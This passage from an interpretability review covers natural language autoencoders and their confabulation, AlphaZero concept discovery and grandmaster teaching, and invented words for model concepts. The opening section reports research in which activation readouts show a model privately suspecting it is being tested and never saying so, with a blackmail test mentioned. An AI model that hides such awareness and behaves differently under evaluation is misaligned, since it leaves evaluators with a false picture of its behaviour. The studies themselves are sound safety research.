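Another reply is that readers can learn which claims to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which appeared at several positions were more often true. They therefore look for repeated themes and put little weight on a detail that appears once. This is sensible, but neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so the verbaliser could make the same mistake at several positions. They also deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the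 reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

These checks concern claims about the text. There are no known answers for checking claims about the model's own state, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions change when they should. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each Opus 4.6 response and looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in 4% of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten tests, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its responses.

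More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it the same on all 11 tests. This is only moderate evidence, because the verbaliser might be responding to the style of an exam question. Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's activations while keeping the prompts the same. Pushing the activations along a direction associated with being tested raised the rate, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The rate isn't a probability, though, because on a test involving blackmail, the model stated its suspicion openly more often than the descriptions revealed it.

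Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor used descriptions written by another model's verbaliser. The swap undid only about 20–60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Anurin concluded that much of the reconstruction comes from common-sense summaries of the preceding text. If so, a reader who already has the text will often learn little from the description, even when it is true.

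### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Anthropic has released its training code, so others can try changes to the method. Neuronpedia, which hosts two of the NLAs, warns users about confabulation and has asked researchers for reliable tests that are hard to game. The post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* attributes the problem to the original reward and claims that a different one reduces it. A full paper is in preparation.

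*Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends training oracles on text the model itself has written, and choosing questions that an oracle can't answer just by recovering nearby words. These changes reduced vagueness and hallucination by a modest but statistically significant amount.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) scored the text directly instead of rebuilding the activation. Their system, AVPO, takes an activation and writes eight guesses at the original text, each up to 64 tokens long. Another model then uses each guess alone to try to answer one question about the gist of the original and one about a detail. The score rewards correct answers, as well as names and numbers that appear in the original, and penalises invented names and numbers. Training then makes the better guesses more likely than the worse ones.

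With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version scored 0.625 on gist and 0.623 on detail, compared with 0.454 and 0.531 for the strongest of the other methods tested. On clinical summaries, which it wasn't trained on, it invented patients' names much less often than the methods trained to answer questions. The main comparison doesn't include an NLA, so it can't show how much AVPO improves on one. The same language model judged the guesses in both training and the main test, which may have inflated the gain.

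The training also made outputs more repetitive. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%. The score compares each guess with the original text, so AVPO can learn to report the text more faithfully, but it isn't rewarded for true statements about what the model is doing with that text.

Denamganaï proposes keeping the NLA but adding the missing comparison to its training, so that it has to score a true account above a false rival. One result suggests this could work. When he replaced the cosine with a small trained formula applied to the reconstructor's output, the formula distinguished original descriptions from lightly altered ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the cosine. But the alterations were cosmetic, and he has not yet tried the formula on false claims. Training on claims about a model's intentions would also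 require examples in which researchers already know what the model intends, for instance because they trained it to have a particular goal.

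## Chess concepts that had no name

A natural language autoencoder can describe an activation only in existing words. If a system has learned something nobody has named, even an accurate description may be long or vague. Chess is a good place to look for such cases because programs have long played better than any person, players have named many ideas, such as forks and pins, and researchers can compare a player's move with a stronger player's choice.

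AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) found that many human chess concepts still appeared in its network during training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025) searched the same program for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They gave the grandmasters only positions and AlphaZero's moves, without naming or describing the concepts.

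### From a choice of moves to a vector

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and choose a line of play. If a concept motivates that plan, it should be more present along the chosen line than along a rejected one, or less present if the plan is to avoid it.

Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction *v* in the activations of one layer. For each candidate, they solved this problem:

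minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … such that *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the activation for the position *t* moves into the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the corresponding activation for the rejected line. A vector of zeros would satisfy these conditions as written, so a working version needs the chosen line to score higher by some margin.

Suppose the margin is 1, and the chosen line's activation minus the rejected line's is (2, 1) after one move and (1, −0.5) after two. The vector (1, 0) scores 2 and 1 on these differences, so it meets both conditions. The vector (0.8, −0.4) also meets them, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 1.2, compared with 1 for (1, 0), so (1, 0) is the better solution. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall.

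The preference for vectors with few non-zero entries depends on the axes, which are less arbitrary here than in a transformer's residual stream because the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. A bigger worry is that the two layers the researchers searched have 16,384 numbers each, and one position gives far fewer conditions than that, so many vectors will meet them by accident. To narrow the choice, the researchers added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan.

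They also searched only positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Such positions are more likely to involve something the program learned late, when it already played very well.

### Teaching a weaker network

Schut and colleagues then checked whether each vector stood for something useful in more than one position. They looked for other positions in which the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one, and called these the concept's prototypes. They taught a student network with some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

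The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. The student could therefore play chess but presumably lacked the concept. The researchers report that this rule eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

Training pushed the student's move probabilities towards those of the finished network. Students trained on prototypes improved faster on new prototypes than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, the students trained on prototypes reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

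However, the students trained on prototypes improved more than those trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. So the prototypes seem to be good general chess lessons, and part of what anyone gains from them may have little to do with the concept.

### The novelty filter

A teachable concept could still be one that every grandmaster knows. To filter these out, Schut and colleagues ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. They put the activations in two tables, with a row for each position, and applied the SVD to each table. The novelty score of a vector *v* is

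min ‖*v* − Σβᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σγᵢ*a*ᵢ‖²

where *h*₁ to *h*ₖ are the first *k* directions from human games, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the first *k* from AlphaZero's games, and the program chooses the weights β and γ to make each error as small as possible.

For example, let *v* be (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the human directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), they can rebuild only (0.6, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), they rebuild *v* exactly, so the score is 0.64. We can compute this score without naming any of the directions, and rotating the axes within either set would not change it.

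The researchers kept only the vectors whose score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors passed both filters.

Passing the filter is weaker evidence of novelty than it may sound. A score barely above zero is enough to pass. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should tend to rebuild them better than directions from human games. Repeating the search on human games and counting how many of those vectors pass would show how strict the filter is. The filter also compares only what happens in games, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely play could pass as new.

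As a second piece of evidence, Schut and colleagues counted the dimensions that each set of games spans. In the two layers they searched, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 and 6,771 dimensions, while human games spanned 7,857 and 6,544. But this count gives a direction that matters in one odd position as much weight as one that matters in every game, so a difference of 3–5% is weak evidence.

### Four grandmasters

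All four participants had won world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player, in three phases:

1. They solved four puzzles per concept, which gave a baseline.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including repeats in the second phase, so only 24 to 32 were different.

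| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

"Solved" means the player found AlphaZero's move. For the fourth player, the published change is +6, which is right only if the missing sixteenth puzzle counts as unsolved. Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

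The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one said a move was part of a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Another comment was that the positions were very complicated and it was hard to see what to do.

### A bishop that takes a detour

In one published puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moves a bishop to the square e3, which follows the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

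A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White gets no immediate win in return and continues to develop. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White is better, but without it White is lost.

We can describe AlphaZero's plan in this one position quite precisely. White first lures the pawn to h6, because the queen sacrifice depends on it. The concept, however, is supposed to be what this position shares with others. In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares the sacrifice of a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical ideas against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. This description would fit many good plans, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear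 exactly what the two positions have in common.

The researchers also tried to describe the concept through its relations to named concepts. They fitted a graph whose links reflect how strongly concepts are related and how often they occur together. It linked the new concept to *space* (how much of the board a player controls) and *recapture*. They explained the positive link from the new concept to *space* by saying that the plan gains space, and the negative link in the other direction by saying that space is easier to gain when a player has little of it. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers gave them after seeing the signs of the links. The graph shows how the concept relates to named ones but does not define it, and a list of nearest neighbours in a word space has the same limit.

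### What caused the improvement

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say the sample is small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describe the gain as statistically significant. That standard error doesn't fit their other figures. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The usual formula then gives a standard error of at least 0.32, however the gains were distributed.

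A gain of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.32 could still be significant, but this calculation treats the concepts as independent even though they came from only four people. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse, all four would have done better one time in 16. Nearly half the total gain also came from the first grandmaster, who had solved nothing at the start.

Even if the improvement is real, the concepts may not have caused it. The experiment with student networks included a control, training on random positions, but the one with grandmasters did not. By the third phase, the grandmasters had practised on 12 or 16 similar puzzles and seen AlphaZero's answers. They could have learned from these that the natural move is usually wrong and that a quiet, strange one is usually right. Distrusting the natural move would have helped them with the bishop puzzle.

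Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas. I find this only partly convincing, because the players still had to learn which kind of non-obvious move counted as correct. A better test would be to show some players AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then give everyone the same final puzzles. If both groups improved equally, the gain would come from general practice with AlphaZero's style.

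### Finding a move and grasping a concept

If the control group did worse, the players would have learned something specific from the examples, but it might not be what the vector represents. Four positions have many things in common, and the vector is only one way of grouping them. The researchers also did not tell the players which puzzles belonged together. There are 5,775 ways to sort 12 puzzles into three groups of four, so a player could easily learn to solve some of them without forming the three concepts.

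*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which people see new chess positions and predict whether the concept applies. The vector determines the right answer for each position, so researchers can measure how often people agree with it. This would be a version of the recovery test that doesn't need words. A player who finds good moves but can't pick out the concept's positions would have learned some chess but not the concept. A player might also recognise the concept but be unable to calculate the moves.

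*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) in effect makes improved performance the test of understanding. It distinguishes weak machine learners, which only improve their own predictions, from strong ones, which also express what they have learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates its hypothesis to people in a form that measurably improves their performance. The chess study doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the grandmasters' scores rose even though nobody had stated a hypothesis.

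Examples can convey information that a short description leaves out. An equation or a diagram can do this for a circle of weekdays because the shape is simple and people already know how to read it. A strong chess player can study positions that share a complicated plan and learn what they have in common before anyone finds a word for it. This depends heavily on the learner, and the same 12 puzzles would probably teach a beginner nothing. The researchers chose world champions because they thought these concepts might be just within such players' reach.

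A concept also has to spread to become part of chess knowledge. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that people must be able to recognise that a machine's strategy is better, learn it from one another and pass it on. The paper cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has not given human experts new intuitions. The chess study tested only the first transfer, from AlphaZero to an expert. A useful next step would be to test whether one of these grandmasters could teach the idea to another.

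### Words made for the purpose

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent words for machine concepts. (Kim also worked on the chess study.) Even if a long description in existing words can convey any concept, they argue, it is hard to combine with other ideas, whereas someone who has the word *house* can also form *houseboat* and *courthouse*. They also think new words would help researchers avoid misleading labels. Researchers who find a unit in a network that responds to positive reviews and call it "sentiment" may assume that it matches the human idea. With an unfamiliar name, they would be more likely to check.

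They tested a simple way to make such words on Gemma, a family of language models from Google. They added a token to the vocabulary and trained only its embedding. Each training example was a prompt containing the new word, with a preferred and a rejected answer. As with the chosen and rejected lines in chess, the difference between the two answers determines what the vector represents.

Two of the words were used to teach the model what people wanted. When the test prompts used the word *ensure*, Gemma never kept to the requested lengths of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, but it did so much more often when a new word replaced *ensure*. Gemma also nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. A second new word, which stood for variety, made its guesses much more varied.

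A third word was used to convey information from the model to people. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own answers to each prompt, then trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" what the word meant, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" what the word meant, Gemma refused to provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often the answers it scored lowest, so a person can learn something about how the model scores answers by trying the word out. But the experiment compared the word with its own negation, so the ordinary word *good* might work just as well.

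People can also ask the model what its new word means. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) did this with questionnaires, and the model correctly described a word trained to produce incorrect answers. Some questions did not produce useful descriptions of some words. The new words also worked better than examples in the prompt at producing answers with several properties at once, such as being both short and likely.

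Some of the model's explanations are no use to a human reader. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts a case from that work in which a model had learned a word for single-sentence answers and gave "lack" as a synonym. When researchers asked for "a lack answer", the responses became much shorter. The synonym worked on the model, but a person who only read it would not guess what it meant.

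A new word can sometimes be useful even if nobody understands it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes training a token to stand for a trait of concern by having the model answer questions about that trait. Developers then use the token as the whole system prompt during further training and remove it before deployment. But a new word for AlphaZero's idea is useful to a chess player only if they have studied enough positions to know what it refers to.
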